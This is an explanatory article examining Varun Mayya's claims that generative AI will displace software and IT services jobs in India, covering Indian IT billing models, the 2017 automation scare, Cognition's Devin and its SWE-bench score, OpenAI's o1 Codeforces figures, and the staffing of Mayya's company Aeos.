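# Varun Mayya's claims that AI will displace jobs in Indian IT and software

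## Varun Mayya and the Indian IT business up to 2022

Varun Mayya is an Indian entrepreneur and YouTuber who talks mainly about technology, business and careers. Since the chatbot ChatGPT was released in late 2022, he has argued that generative AI (AI systems that produce text, code, images, sound or video on request) will take over much software and other white-collar work. This matters in India because close to six million people there work in the technology industry, many of them for companies that supply engineers to clients abroad. How many jobs AI will displace, counting both jobs lost and hires that would otherwise have been made, depends partly on how those companies charge for their work and what they give their youngest employees to do.

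### Mayya's career to 2023

Mayya studied computer science engineering at the Manipal Institute of Technology. In CrazyEngineers' *Jobspire Story*, an early interview, he recalled programming video games and doing freelance design work as a teenager. In August 2014, six months before graduating, he and three college friends started Jobspire, a recruitment website where applicants could see photographs of a startup's office and staff before applying. He told CrazyEngineers that the founders funded it with nearly 3 million rupees from a T-shirt business they had run at college. In Khan's *'Pyjama Profit' author Varun Mayya talks about JobSpire, Avalon Voices and more* (2021), he said they had pooled their earnings from Upwork, a website where freelancers bid for clients' projects. The two accounts are compatible. Mayya later drew on his freelancing experience to give advice.

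Jobspire raised $262,000 in August 2015. By May 2017 it claimed to work with over 1,000 companies and have nearly 200,000 registered users, according to Inc42's *JustCode Acquires Online Job Recruitment Startup Jobspire*. That year the founders sold it to JustCode, a New York company with a platform for interviewing programmers. The founders said at the time that American companies signed contracts with them for $2,000 to $20,000, while they charged $200 to $500 in India. Anyone with Indian costs who could charge American prices stood to gain from this gap. The big outsourcing firms had been doing so for decades, and a freelancer could try it alone on a site such as Upwork.

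Mayya's *Pyjama Profit* (2018), written with the designer Abhinav Chhikara, is a 136-page guide to that kind of freelancing. Its publisher, Bloomsbury India, presented it as a book for millennials who wanted to earn a sustainable living online without a full-time job. The book's method is to learn a skill that people will pay for, using a list of online courses, then bid for projects, write proposals and personalized emails to possible clients, and build a personal brand to attract more work. Goodreads reviewers mention marketing, content writing, design and web development among the careers it covers.

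One of those reviews, from 2020, also describes chapters on skills that would stay in demand for at least ten years and on the need to keep learning new ones as automation spreads. So Mayya was already treating automation as a career risk in 2018, and he advised learning another skill of the same general kind. Generative AI later cast doubt on that advice, because it can produce articles, designs and web pages on request and can match a beginner's work most easily.

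By the time of the book, Mayya was running Avalon Labs, a 40-person holding company. The author biography in New Asian Writing's *Bloomsbury to Publish Pyjama Profit by Varun Mayya & Abhinav Chhikara* lists AI among the technologies the company dabbled in. In 2019 he founded Avalon Meta with Abhinav Arora and Shashank Udupa. It began as an online community, added courses, and then built its own software for hosting communities, which Mayya described to Khan as a simpler version of the chat platform Discord. The software became Scenes, which let online creators run communities and charge for them. Inc42's *Unacademy's Graphy Acquires Scenes To Strengthen Creator Offerings* (2023) reports that Graphy, a subsidiary of the Indian online education company Unacademy, announced on June 21, 2023 that it had bought Scenes for an undisclosed sum.

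Meanwhile Mayya had built a YouTube channel on business, education, virtual reality and gaming, including a good deal of career advice for young people. When Khan asked him in 2021 what students should do, he told them to "skill up", saying the world had ample opportunities for skilled people. He also praised the internet for its distribution, meaning the ability to reach an audience or customers rather than to make the product. He said that adding a few points to a printed book would have taken another three months of writing and publishing, but he could add them online at once. In 2022 he founded Aeos, a company that makes videos with the help of AI.

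This background gave Mayya direct experience of freelancing and of how startups hire. It prepared him less well to forecast what would happen to the large outsourcing companies, since he had made his career outside them. Jobspire and Scenes both sold a product, and a product company can serve more customers without hiring in proportion, whereas much of Indian IT has had to add staff as it took on more work.

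### How Indian IT services companies earn money

People often use "Indian IT" to cover several kinds of business. IT services companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys, build, test and maintain software for client companies. Business process outsourcing (BPO) firms handle call centers, payroll, accounting and similar work for clients elsewhere. Product companies write their own software and sell the same program to many customers. In *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the industry body Nasscom estimated total revenue of $315 billion for the fiscal year ending in March 2026, including $149 billion from IT services, $63 billion from engineering and research, $59 billion from BPO and only $23 billion from software products. Hardware made up the rest.

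Foreign companies also employ engineers in India directly, in offices called global capability centers. There were more than 1,750 of these in 2024, according to Nasscom's *The Tech Industry in India likely to reach milestone $300Bn Revenue* (2025), and multinationals accounted for about half of the industry's export revenue. An engineer in one of these centers may write much the same code as an engineer at TCS, but no outsourcing firm earns a margin on the hours.

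That margin comes from a difference in wages. Kashish, who writes a newsletter for the Indian brokerage Zerodha, gives the example of work that costs $150 an hour in New York. An Indian firm passes it to engineers in Bengaluru who cost a fraction of that, keeps the difference, and grows by hiring more engineers. Firms traditionally used headcount billing, in which the client pays for the number of people assigned and the hours they work.

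A firm that bills by headcount has little reason to save labor, and some reason to put more people on a project than it needs. Suppose, hypothetically, that a firm bills $30 an hour for each of 20 engineers, who cost it $12 an hour each. If they all work 160 hours in a month, the client pays $96,000 and the firm keeps $57,600 after wages. If a new tool allows ten engineers to do the same job at the same hourly rate, the client pays $48,000 and the firm keeps $28,800. Doubling productivity has halved the firm's income from the project. Under a fixed price of $96,000, the firm would have kept $76,800, at least until the client or a competitor forced the price down.

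Firms responded to this incentive. According to MIT Technology Review's *India Warily Eyes AI* (2017), they hired inexpensive young people in large numbers, including poorly skilled ones, because a bigger team justified a bigger bill. The article described the practice as already declining, with clients paying for outcomes instead, but that was probably premature for the industry as a whole. Kashish found executives publicly giving up on the link between headcount and revenue only in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. Even early in that year, the chief financial officer of Infosys did not expect the entire pricing model to change within the next year or so. So when ChatGPT appeared, the number of engineers on the payroll was still a fair guide to what a large IT services company could earn.

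The same arithmetic shaped the workforce. A typical project team was a pyramid, with a few experienced people at the top who dealt with the client and designed the system, some team leaders below them, and a wide base of freshers, as Indians call new graduates in a first job. Freshers cost the least, so the firm gained by giving them as much of the work as they could handle. In practice this meant tasks that a senior engineer could specify beforehand and check afterwards, such as routine coding and manual testing. For routine coding, someone senior can divide a program into small parts and say what each must do, leaving a fresher to write it. For manual testing, the tester works through a list of steps and reports where the software differs from what it should do.

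Tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results are also easier to automate. Chetan Dube, whose company IPsoft sold an automated customer service agent, made this point rudely when he called India "nothing but the blue-collar worker of IT" in MIT Technology Review. Dube had a product to sell, but the article's other examples suggest something similar. Employees at the BPO firm Genpact spent much of their time copying information between computer systems, and the company had been automating that work since 2014.

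Another weakness of the pyramid was that freshers who stayed received regular promotions and raises, and over the years became mid-level engineers whose pay was hard to recover from clients. A firm had to keep hiring freshers to hold down its average costs. This is why campus recruitment figures are so important to the industry, and why a technology that does a fresher's work could hurt prospective recruits before it affects current employees.

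### The size of the sector and the families behind it

Nasscom put the technology workforce at 5.67 million in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024 and 5.8 million a year later. Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026* reports an expected 5.95 million for the following year. Some news reports give the 5.67 million figure for March 2025, but Nasscom explicitly gives it for the earlier year. The sector accounts for over 7% of India's GDP, according to Deccan Herald's *Adapt or perish*, a Reuters report on layoffs at TCS in 2025.

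The IT sector's six million workers are a small share of India's workforce, but the sector has historically hired most of the country's engineers, and there are few comparable employers. MIT Technology Review reported in 2017 that about 12 million Indians were entering the workforce each year, while the eight biggest sectors of the formal economy, including IT, had created only 135,000 jobs in 2015. The prospect of an IT job was one reason families sent their children to university.

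K.S. Sunil Kumar, one of the people in that article, is an example of how much a family could depend on one IT salary. His father wove silk saris on a handloom in a village a few hundred miles from Bangalore. After joining the IT company Tech Mahindra in 2008, Kumar borrowed $47,000 to buy a house in the city for himself, his parents and his two brothers. By 2017 he was earning close to $17,000 a year. That April, two days after promoting him, the company asked him to resign.

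### The automation scare of 2017

Kumar lost his job in a wave of layoffs that many people blamed on automation, more than five years before ChatGPT was released. The business newspaper Mint calculated that India's seven largest IT firms would lay off at least 56,000 employees in 2017. Vishal Sikka, then chief executive of Infosys, said that March that AI would replace 60 to 70 percent of the industry's current jobs within ten years unless the industry kept evolving. HfS Research, a firm that studies the sector, had predicted a net loss of 480,000 Indian jobs by 2021. Dube recalled giving a similar warning in 2005, when he told a meeting of IT companies in Mumbai that automation would bring an existential crisis. He said he read the next morning that he had predicted the death of Indian outsourcing.

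Automation probably did not cause most of the 2017 layoffs. Kumar, who designed aircraft components to clients' specifications, insisted that software could not have done his job. Devika Narayan, a sociologist then at the University of Minnesota, told MIT Technology Review that many of the big firms were overstaffed and that American clients had become wary, for political reasons, of sending work overseas. She suspected companies of blaming automation for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Infosys said that automation had freed 11,000 of its 200,000 employees from repetitive tasks and that it had moved them to other work. Somak Roy, an analyst at Forrester Research, estimated that machines alone were doing only a quarter of the most easily automated work.

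The better evidence for displacement was in recruitment. Pankaj Bansal, who ran the human resources firm PeopleStrong, estimated that automation had eliminated three or four in every ten of the lowest-level jobs over two years, mostly by reducing hiring. He also estimated that the sector's annual recruitment had fallen from 400,000 people to between 140,000 and 160,000. Bansal's firm supplied engineers to IT companies, so he was well placed to notice a drop, but his figures cannot separate the effect of automation from that of weak demand or the overstaffing that Narayan described.

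The industry grew from nearly four million employees in 2017 to 5.8 million in the year to March 2025, which is hard to reconcile with HfS's forecast of a lasting net loss of jobs. Sangeeta Gupta, a senior vice president at Nasscom, predicted in 2017 that the sector would add 2.5 to 3 million jobs by 2025, but it added only about 1.8 million. The comparison is rough because Nasscom restated part of its headcount in 2024. Another of Gupta's forecasts was more accurate. The industry had needed three million employees to reach its first $100 billion in annual revenue, and she expected the next $100 billion to take only 1.2 to 2 million more. Based on the published totals, each additional $100 billion since 2017 has come with roughly 1.3 to 1.4 million extra workers, less than half the earlier ratio.

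## The first warnings, from ChatGPT to Devin, late 2022 to spring 2024

Mayya seems to have given his first long interview on AI and jobs in early 2023, to the podcaster Bijay Gautam. *SCARY Future with AI and How to Save our Jobs* (2023), a 39-minute episode of The Inspiring Talk, came out on February 13, less than eleven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the episode's description, Gautam assumed that AI was already taking over jobs. He promised listeners advice on which skills would become important and how to join the top 1% in their occupation. He called Mayya "bullish about AI" and warned that the episode might scare people. No transcript seems to have been published, so this paragraph relies on Gautam's description rather than Mayya's own words.

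The premise was premature for software, because AI tools could save a programmer time but couldn't complete a job without supervision. ChatGPT could write a short program on request, but the user had to copy out the code, run it and report any errors. GitHub Copilot, then the leading AI tool for programmers, suggested code as they typed.

The advice to join the top 1% may help an individual, but it cannot help the workforce as a whole, because 1% of the 5.67 million technology workers Nasscom counted in March 2024 is only about 57,000 people. It is also harder for freshers to follow if AI takes over the routine tasks on which they learn their trade. In 2021 Mayya had told students simply to "skill up". If Gautam's phrase reflects what he said two years later, Mayya had come to think that being skilled was not enough.

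Mayya may also have had some first-hand experience of automating code. He reportedly made AutoCodePro, a tool that turns a description of an app into editable code for browser extensions, websites and mobile apps. Toolbit's *AutoCode Pro*, a software directory entry, recommends the tool to people who cannot program but does not confirm who made it. AutoCodePro probably came too late to influence the February interview. If it used code from Smol Developer, it cannot be older than May 2023, when the programmer Shawn Wang released that tool. Smol Developer was one of the first text-to-code tools to attract wide attention. According to AgentWiki's *Smol Developer*, it took a single prompt, presented a plan for a person to review, and then generated all the files of a program.

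### Other warnings in India in 2023

Many others had the same worry. Bloomberg's *India's 5 Million Coders Will Reckon With an AI Jobpocalypse* (April 2023) called the displacement of software engineers a remote prospect but argued that no country would suffer more from it than India. Palash Hade, a newly qualified engineer in the article, was losing sleep over it. He had enrolled in an online data science degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, hoping to stand out if competition for jobs grew, which was much the same remedy as the one on Gautam's podcast.

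In May 2023, Nithin Kamath, the founder of Zerodha, wrote that it took his company 30 minutes to integrate ChatGPT and realize that more than 20% of jobs could be automated, though he had not cut those jobs. *The Big Jobs Debate* (D'Monte, 2023) quoted him as evidence that white-collar workers now had more to fear than the blue-collar workers whom earlier technologies had affected.

Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the British AI company Stability AI, went further that July and predicted that Indian developers would lose jobs within two years. Analytics Vidhya's *AI Surge* (2023) connected the forecast with TCS, Infosys and Wipro. Mostaque also expected ChatGPT to run on phones without an internet connection by 2024, which did not happen. In March 2025, a few months before the two years ended, Nasscom's count of the technology workforce was still rising, although outsourced programmers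 could have lost jobs while the total grew.

The clearest Indian case of displacement that year was in customer support. The head of Dukaan, an e-commerce startup, announced on Twitter that he had replaced 90% of his support staff with a chatbot. Royle (2023) reported in *CEO slammed for replacing 90% of his company's support staff* that many people condemned him as heartless and tone-deaf. They were angry at an employer who had dismissed people and boasted about it, so their reaction doesn't show how audiences received Mayya's warnings. Published reactions to Mayya's statements from this period are hard to find.

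### How Devin worked

On March 12, 2024, the American startup Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Devin was a coding agent, an AI system that plans a programming task, writes and runs code, reads the errors and tries again with little human help. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Scott Wu (2024) presented Devin as a teammate that could work alongside an engineer or complete tasks alone for the engineer to review.

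Devin worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer where mistakes could do little damage. It had a shell, where it typed commands to install software and run programs, a code editor for reading and changing files, and a browser for looking things up. LeadDev's *What is Devin and can it really replace developers* (2024) explains that a user typed a request in plain language and Devin set out a plan. It then edited a file, ran the program and fed the result back into the underlying language model, which chose the next step. In one of Cognition's examples, Devin received a report of a bug in how sympy, a Python library for algebra, calculated logarithms. It set up the software, reproduced the bug, and wrote and tested a fix.

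The loop was the main advance over ChatGPT because it automated the copying, running and reporting that people had done themselves. Cognition's founders developed it gradually. Their first agents, in late 2023, worked on competitive programming problems and only delivered finished code. The newsletter Turing Post dates the breakthrough to around Christmas, when a prototype fixed a blocked server without help. It also credits Wang, the creator of Smol Developer, with the phrase "AI software engineer".

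### What the score of 13.86% meant

Cognition supported its claim with a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems that users and developers had reported in open-source Python projects such as Django and scikit-learn. The system receives a report and the project's code, and has to change the code to fix the problem. A solution counts only if the automated tests that failed because of the problem now pass, and the tests that passed before still do.

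Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted. The best earlier result was 1.96%, or 4.80% for systems that had been told which files to edit, which Devin was not. Cognition used a random quarter of the test's 2,294 problems, so the score represents about 79 successes in 570 attempts. The result on the whole test would probably have been between 11% and 17%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The comparison was still uneven, because the earlier systems had mostly written a correction in one attempt without being able to run it. The two scores therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the loop of running and revising code and how much from a better model.

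The test resembles some of the work given to junior members of an Indian project team, because someone else has already described the fault and there is a reliable way to check the answer. It doesn't cover working out what a client wants, designing a system or deciding whether a change is worth making. Devin's score was not high, but a high score would have been worse news for freshers than for their supervisors.

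### The doubts about Devin

In *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, pointed out that Devin had failed on about six of every seven problems. He expected a junior engineer to do at least as well and a senior one to solve nearly all of them, though he had not given engineers the same test. He was right that the public had seen only Cognition's own videos, and he found no sign that Devin had written any of the company's website. Devin seemed to him an unfinished prototype, and more of a coding assistant than a replacement for a developer.

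Orosz also suspected a commercial motive. More than 1.3 million developers were paying for GitHub Copilot, and a startup selling another assistant would struggle to take them from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Promising to replace the engineer was one of the few ways left to get attention. This is a reason to distrust the publicity, but the company may still have made something new.

The most damaging check concerned freelancing, the work Mayya had started with. Cognition claimed Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, and released a video of it getting a computer vision model to run. Carl Brown, a programmer with the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the job advertisement. The client had asked for instructions for setting up a model on a rented Amazon server, and Devin did not supply them. Analytics India Magazine reports that Brown reproduced Devin's results by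 preparing a suitable server and running two commands. Some of the errors Devin was shown fixing were in files it had created. Brown examined only one job, but Cognition had chosen it for the video.

Few people could try Devin and judge it for themselves, because Cognition put applicants on a waitlist and did not put Devin on general sale until December 2024. Those who got in early described their impressions but did not give success rates. A.Team's *What Does It Mean to Be a Software Engineer*, published a week after the launch, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that working with Devin could "feel like seeing the future". A.Team's chief executive found it "heavy but promising".

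Users continued to find Devin uneven. On the forum Hacker News, xmprt wrote that agents such as Devin sometimes did in minutes what would take a senior engineer a few hours, but at other times made simple mistakes and went around in circles however much help they received. The same user valued junior engineers for being coachable and saw no sign that agents were. This is one person's account, but coachability matters to IT services companies, which hire freshers partly for the engineers they will become, and Devin's score could not measure it.

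### The argument from the rate of improvement

One answer to these doubts was that Devin's first score mattered less than how quickly it had been reached. Mowshowitz (2024), in *Breakthrough in AI agents*, called Devin "a quantum leap over known past efforts" at carrying out long tasks and recovering from mistakes. The best published SWE-bench result without hints had risen sevenfold in the five months since the benchmark appeared the previous October. But two scores are weak evidence of a trend, especially when the earlier one is close to zero and the methods differ.

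The argument is stronger when based on how much labor an agent saves at different success rates. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to fix a fault and 20 minutes to check an agent's attempt. Seven faults take the engineer 14 hours. If the agent correctly fixes one of the seven, the engineer spends 2 hours and 20 minutes checking all the attempts and 12 hours fixing the other six faults, which is slightly longer than working alone. If the agent fixes five, the total falls to 6 hours and 20 minutes. An agent can therefore improve a good deal before it saves any labor, then quickly begin to save a lot. On these assumptions, Orosz was right that Devin was no substitute for an engineer in March 2024, but it would still have been a mistake to feel reassured.

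Orosz's forecast has proved less accurate than his description of the product. He expected better coding assistants and doubted that AI developers would do most of the work, but coding agents in 2026 often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Devin also found customers, and in March 2025 Wu said it had become the top contributor of code changes in some of their projects, according to TBPN Digest's *Scott Wu of Cognition AI on Devin becoming teams' top code committer* (2025). Wu was selling Devin, however, and the number of changes is weak evidence of their difficulty. He estimated that repetitive work, such as updating the outside software that a program relies on, takes up 90% of an engineer's time, and thought Devin would free people for design. Companies that bill by headcount charge clients for those repetitive hours too.

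Orosz argued that better agents need not mean fewer engineers, and there was precedent for this view. People had been promising to make programmers unnecessary since the 1960s. COBOL, a programming language that dates from 1959, was supposed to let business staff write their own software, but it created a demand for COBOL programmers instead. Maxx Metti, an AI specialist at A.Team, made the narrower prediction that within two to four years, one senior developer using generative AI could be as effective as the same developer with two or three juniors. Both could be right, because cheaper software could increase the total demand for it while each team needs fewer beginners. That would be a problem for an industry that relies on hiring freshers.

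In *On Devin*, the full version of the same post, Mowshowitz also worried that agents would write programs without regard to maintenance, and would not tell a manager that a project was a bad idea. Maintenance is a large part of what IT services companies sell, so badly written code might bring them work, at least until agents could maintain it too.

Indian technology workers were divided. In *Is the AI developer a genuine threat to jobs*, a discussion on the workplace forum Grapevine that started from Orosz's article, one anonymous user had accepted that AI would take people's jobs before they knew it. Another replied that automation needs standards and the world has few of them, since even addresses follow different conventions in India, America, China and Panama. Neither was responding to Mayya. No transcript or article seems to record what he said about Devin that spring, so it is unclear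 which side he took.

### The Neon Show interview

Mayya did discuss job losses at about that time, in The Neon Show's *Varun Mayya On India Vs America, AI Creators, Job Loss*. The podcast's page gives no date, but one chapter is about Apple's dispute with the US Justice Department, which sued the company on March 21, 2024. The host introduced Mayya as one of India's most promising AI content creators. The conversation lasted well over an hour, and about 16 minutes of it covered whether AI would replace creators, whether Sora would change how they worked, and which sectors AI would affect most. A later chapter discussed AI's unreliability, with a controversy in India over Google's Gemini as the example.

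Mayya had a direct interest in Sora, OpenAI's system for generating video from written descriptions, because his company Aeos already made videos with AI. OpenAI published impressive samples in February 2024, some of them with what A.Team's newsletter called "a different set of physics", but did not release the system to the public until December. Much as with Devin, anyone predicting Sora's effect on creators that spring had to rely largely on examples its maker had selected. By 2026, Mayya would regard creators as fairly safe.

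The chapter on the most affected sectors ran for just over eight minutes, longer than those on creators or Sora. Its title does not name the sectors, and neither IT services nor BPO appears in the published descriptions of this interview or the one with Gautam. Mayya was warning about AI and jobs by then, but it is uncertain whether he was already making Mostaque's more specific 2023 claim about Indian outsourcing.

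## From warning to career advice, October 2024 to 2026

In *Career Advice For A World After AI*, a 23-minute YouTube video released on October 1, Mayya (2024) said AI was taking over programmers' work. He wrote in the description that AI was "now outperforming 93% of programmers" and that the job market was changing dramatically. But he spent little of the video on this warning. The chapter titled "The end of traditional coding" lasts 54 seconds, and the one before it, on OpenAI's o1 model, lasts 56. He spent more than four minutes on why he had become a content creator and how his company made videos, and nearly seven minutes on outcomes, independent thinking, management and customers.

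In 2023, Inspiring Talk promoted Mayya's career tips as a way to join the top 1% of one's occupation. By late 2024, he was advising people to change what they sold.

The argument runs roughly as follows. AI can write code well, so the ability to write it earns less. Clients still want working software, so people should move to outcome-based work, in which the client pays for results rather than hours. This work means directing AI systems and taking responsibility for what they produce, much as a manager does for a team. When many people can make the same thing, those who understand customers or already have an audience gain the advantage. In the description, Mayya called distribution and customer insight "the new superpowers" and suggested that content creators might be the next big winners.

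### Where the figure of 93% came from

The first step of this argument depends on a number that almost certainly comes from *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI's announcement of o1 on September 12, 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. It tested several models in simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where people compete to solve short programming problems, and compared the models' ratings with those of human contestants.

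| Model | Codeforces rating | Contestants it outperformed | Available to the public on October 1, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% | Yes |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62% | Yes |
| o1-mini | 1,650 | 86% | Yes |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% | No |
| o1 with extra training for contests | 1,807 | 93% | No |

The model that reached 93% was therefore a specialist, which OpenAI had trained further in programming for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition for school students. Mayya's viewers could not use it. On the Codeforces scale, a contestant rated 400 points above a rival is a ten-to-one favorite to finish ahead. By that measure, the specialist would have been expected to beat o1-preview about 24 times in 25.

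The specialist outperformed 93% of Codeforces contestants, a group that includes many students and excludes most working programmers. If all programmers had entered, it might have beaten more than 93% of them, because a professional who had never practiced contest problems would probably do worse than a regular contestant. The larger mistake is to treat contest results as a measure of how well it could do a programmer's job.

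A Codeforces contest usually gives people two or three hours to solve several separate problems. Each problem specifies the input, the required output, and the time and memory limits. The program often fits on a page, hidden tests check whether it is correct, and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. An engineer at an IT services company more often changes a large system that other people wrote, for a client who may not have decided exactly what it should do. The engineer has to find the relevant code, avoid breaking the rest, and explain the change to whoever maintains it next. SWE-bench, the test Cognition had used for Devin that March, was closer to this work.

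Like a fresher's assignments, contest problems come with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. But the hard part of a contest is usually finding a clever method, which routine coding seldom requires. The o1 results were good evidence that models were getting better at reasoning about code, but they weren't a reliable guide to how many programmers those models could replace. In the University of Waterloo's *Is software engineering dead?*, from March 2026, Mei Nagappan, a computer scientist who studies how well AI finds bugs and generates tests, was still warning students about exaggeration. By then coding agents were doing far more of the job than in 2024, so Mayya was more accurate about the direction of change than about the number.

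### Selling results instead of tools

Mayya explained the business side of his advice in Truthseeker Musings' *Our 2024*, a first-person account of his company Aeos from early 2025. Its subsidiary, Aeos Labs, began by building software products, including one that put GPT on WhatsApp, one that made video thumbnails, and the text-to-code tool AutoCodePro. This confirms that AutoCodePro came from Mayya's company. Labs then gave up on selling such tools for $5 or $10 and used them internally to provide services. Mayya reasoned that executives are busy, dislike software with a hundred options, and would rather pay someone to deliver the finished work, whatever tools that person uses.

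His second reason came from building community software at his previous company, which had taught him that distribution matters more than the product. He thought many software tools of the 2010s had succeeded more by ranking well in Google searches than through exceptional engineering. So many similar products now advertised on his channels that he could tell when a market was saturated. He expected technology to become a commodity and to trade places with media in status. This was the nearest he came in the essay to a forecast for programmers, and he said nothing specific there about jobs at companies such as TCS or Infosys.

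The advice makes sense for someone who runs a business and can switch from hourly billing to a fixed price, keeping some of the money AI saves on labor. A fresher at an IT services company cannot make that switch alone. The employer negotiates the contract, a senior colleague talks to the client, and the fresher receives a salary either way.

freeCodeCamp's *The New Definition of Software Engineering in the Age of AI* describes a shift similar to the one Mayya described, from rewarding effort to rewarding impact, and argues that AI is replacing routine execution work rather than all software engineers. If that is correct, engineers with enough experience to notice an AI system's mistakes are best placed to follow Mayya's advice, and most of them gained that experience by doing the routine work.

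### What became of Pyjama Profit

Mayya also looked back at his 2018 freelancing guide in a 99-second chapter of the video, titled "Pyjama Profit: Right and wrong". The title shows that he no longer stood by the whole book, but not which parts he rejected.

Mayya later wrote in Truthseeker Musings that taste and execution were becoming more valuable than skills. This undermines the first half of the book's method, learning a marketable skill. The second half, finding clients and building a personal brand, remains more useful because a personal brand is a small form of distribution. Beginners could once use the income from simple jobs to build a reputation, but if AI takes those jobs, they will need a reputation before they can find paid work.

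### Avatars, editors and the staff of Aeos

Aeos is the best available test of Mayya's advice because he runs the company on the same principles. Its most visible product is his AI avatar, a video likeness that speaks a script in a cloned voice. He began experimenting in February 2023 with Wav2Lip, a program that matches a person's lip movements to a recording. He says established creators ridiculed his belief that people would watch AI presenters. By early 2025 his account was getting 60 to 100 million views a month. Other people ran the avatar for him, while he and Achina Sirohi Mayya, his wife and co-founder, spent most of their time on the company.

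In January 2026, Mayya described to the Indian business publication YourStory a production process built around scripts and AI avatars. He said that Aeos had made 2,000 videos in a month with 500 staff, and that its margins were three to four times those of an ordinary video company. Avatars don't need studio bookings or second takes, which would explain some of the difference. But the margin figure is Mayya's own, and it depends on what he counts as an ordinary company.

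The more surprising number is the 500 employees. eChai Ventures' *AI video*, a guide for startup founders, cites Mayya as producing more than 1,000 videos a month "with a tiny team", and argues that software has replaced nearly everything an agency used to charge for. But in early 2025, when Aeos was making about 1,000 videos a month, it already had more than 300 full-time employees and was hiring 30 to 50 people a month. The guide's description is wrong about the company, though it might fit the few people who run Mayya's avatar.

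Between early 2025 and January 2026, Aeos's output doubled while its staff grew by about two-thirds, so monthly videos per employee rose from about 3.3 to about 4. At the earlier rate, 2,000 videos would have required 600 people, so Aeos may have avoided hiring about 100. The estimate is crude, because some employees don't make videos, a short clip takes less work than a documentary, and the earlier figures are minimums. Mayya had expected to employ more than 1,000 people within about 18 months. A year later the company was growing too slowly to reach that number, possibly because the tools had improved, as he had hoped, or because it had won less business than he expected.

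AI has replaced some tasks at Aeos. The company films people in front of a giant LED screen showing backgrounds made with the image generator Midjourney, and Mayya wrote in Truthseeker Musings that it therefore employs almost no colorists, the specialists who adjust the color of footage. Presenters also have less to do. But editors were in such demand that their salaries had risen. Achina Mayya's editing school had trained more than 3,000 of them over several years, and Varun Mayya considered access to its graduates one of the company's main advantages. When AI makes one stage of production cheap, a company can make more videos and then needs more people for the stages that AI does less well.

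For the television series Mirzapur, Labs worked on a campaign that used AI to put users' faces into a trailer, and 60,000 people a day took part. No film crew could have done that by hand, so it is hard to name anyone who lost work. Labs has also built a prototype for the property developer Godrej Properties that reads job applicants' resumes, interviews them by voice and scores them. That is ordinary white-collar work, and Mayya presented the savings in staff time as a benefit. He also reassured readers that a person remained involved and that interviews weren't "getting automated anytime soon", a milder forecast than he was making for programmers.

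Every, an American media company, reports a similar experience. In *Transcript*, an interview about his essay "After Automation", Shipper says his company automated everything it could and tripled its headcount. He argues that AI makes yesterday's expertise cheap and creates more work for people. But Every and Aeos were both young, fast-growing companies, and their growth doesn't show what happened to the agencies and studios that lost customers to cheaper rivals. Mayya wrote that Aeos could hardly have funded itself without generative AI. Its 500 jobs are therefore partly a product of AI, but they don't show that overall employment in video production has grown.

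### Are creators an exception?

In the YourStory interview, Mayya said AI would do little to disrupt creators with loyal audiences. This may seem inconsistent, since AI can write a script, imitate a voice and generate a face at least as easily as it can replace a software engineer. Aeos does all three of these creative tasks every day.

The exception for successful creators is consistent with Mayya's argument about programmers. He argued that the ability to produce something loses value once AI can produce it too, and he applied the same rule to video. A successful creator also has an audience, which a rival cannot generate with a better model. His avatar supports this, because viewers kept watching when a synthetic Mayya replaced the real one, so they must have valued something other than his physical presence on camera.

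However, this protects only the person or company that owns the audience. Freelance scriptwriters, voice artists and camera operators also make videos for a living, but their position is closer to a programmer's. The audience's loyalty may also be less secure than Mayya suggests. If people will watch an avatar of someone they know, some will presumably watch an invented character, and a competitor can produce any number of those.

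Newcomers also have to compete for limited viewing time as AI lets everyone publish more. Mayya expected similar competition in software to make the big products bigger and leave new ones struggling to break out, and the same reasoning applies to channels. Aeos's own channels had 7 million subscribers and followers by early 2025, up from under 500,000 two years earlier, and someone starting now would be competing with them. "Build distribution" is therefore good advice for people who already have some or who start early, but like the advice to join the top 1%, it cannot work for most of the people who receive it.

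### Responses, and the question of self-interest

Few people seem to have published a detailed response to Mayya's claims since mid-2024, and his large audience doesn't show that people agree with him, only that they are interested. The Indian debate about a similar warning suggests how programmers divide. In February 2026 Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, also an Aeos client, suggested that people who write code for a living consider alternative livelihoods. South First's *Vembu's alternative livelihoods warning jolts coders* found that the two sides were often arguing about different things. Many critics attacked the idea that software engineering was finished, while many supporters defended the narrower claim that routine coding was losing its economic value.

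Mayya's language could support either reading. The 93% figure encourages the broader one. "The end of traditional coding" also sounds like the broader claim, but in the same video's description he wrote of the "evolution" of coding jobs and the rise of roles managing AI. His practical advice makes sense only on the narrower reading, because there would be no point in learning to manage coding systems if nobody needed software engineers.

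Other critics questioned the motives of those spreading fear about jobs. Stout (2026), the chief executive of webAI, argued in *The billion-dollar justification* that the largest AI companies, which are his competitors, need people to fear for their jobs. Outlook Business' *Are Silicon Valley Techbros Overhyping the AI Job Threat?* similarly accused American technology leaders of stoking fear, and companies of using AI as a convenient explanation for restructuring. freeCodeCamp complained that some developers were "steering the fear to their individual benefits".

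These critics had other targets, but their objection also applies to Mayya, judging by his own account of Aeos. He wrote in Truthseeker Musings that he concentrated on content because he knew it would bring the most business to the company's subsidiaries, which sell AI services and AI-assisted videos. Viewers who become convinced that AI is about to transform white-collar work are more likely to become customers. Being a well-known creator also gets him early access to new models. He considered this a big advantage over competitors, and he might lose it if he became hostile to the companies that make the models. He also earns money from his career advice. Penguin's *Varun Mayya* lists *The Content Creator Handbook*, which he wrote with Achina Mayya, and the couple's editing school trains people for the industry he recommends.

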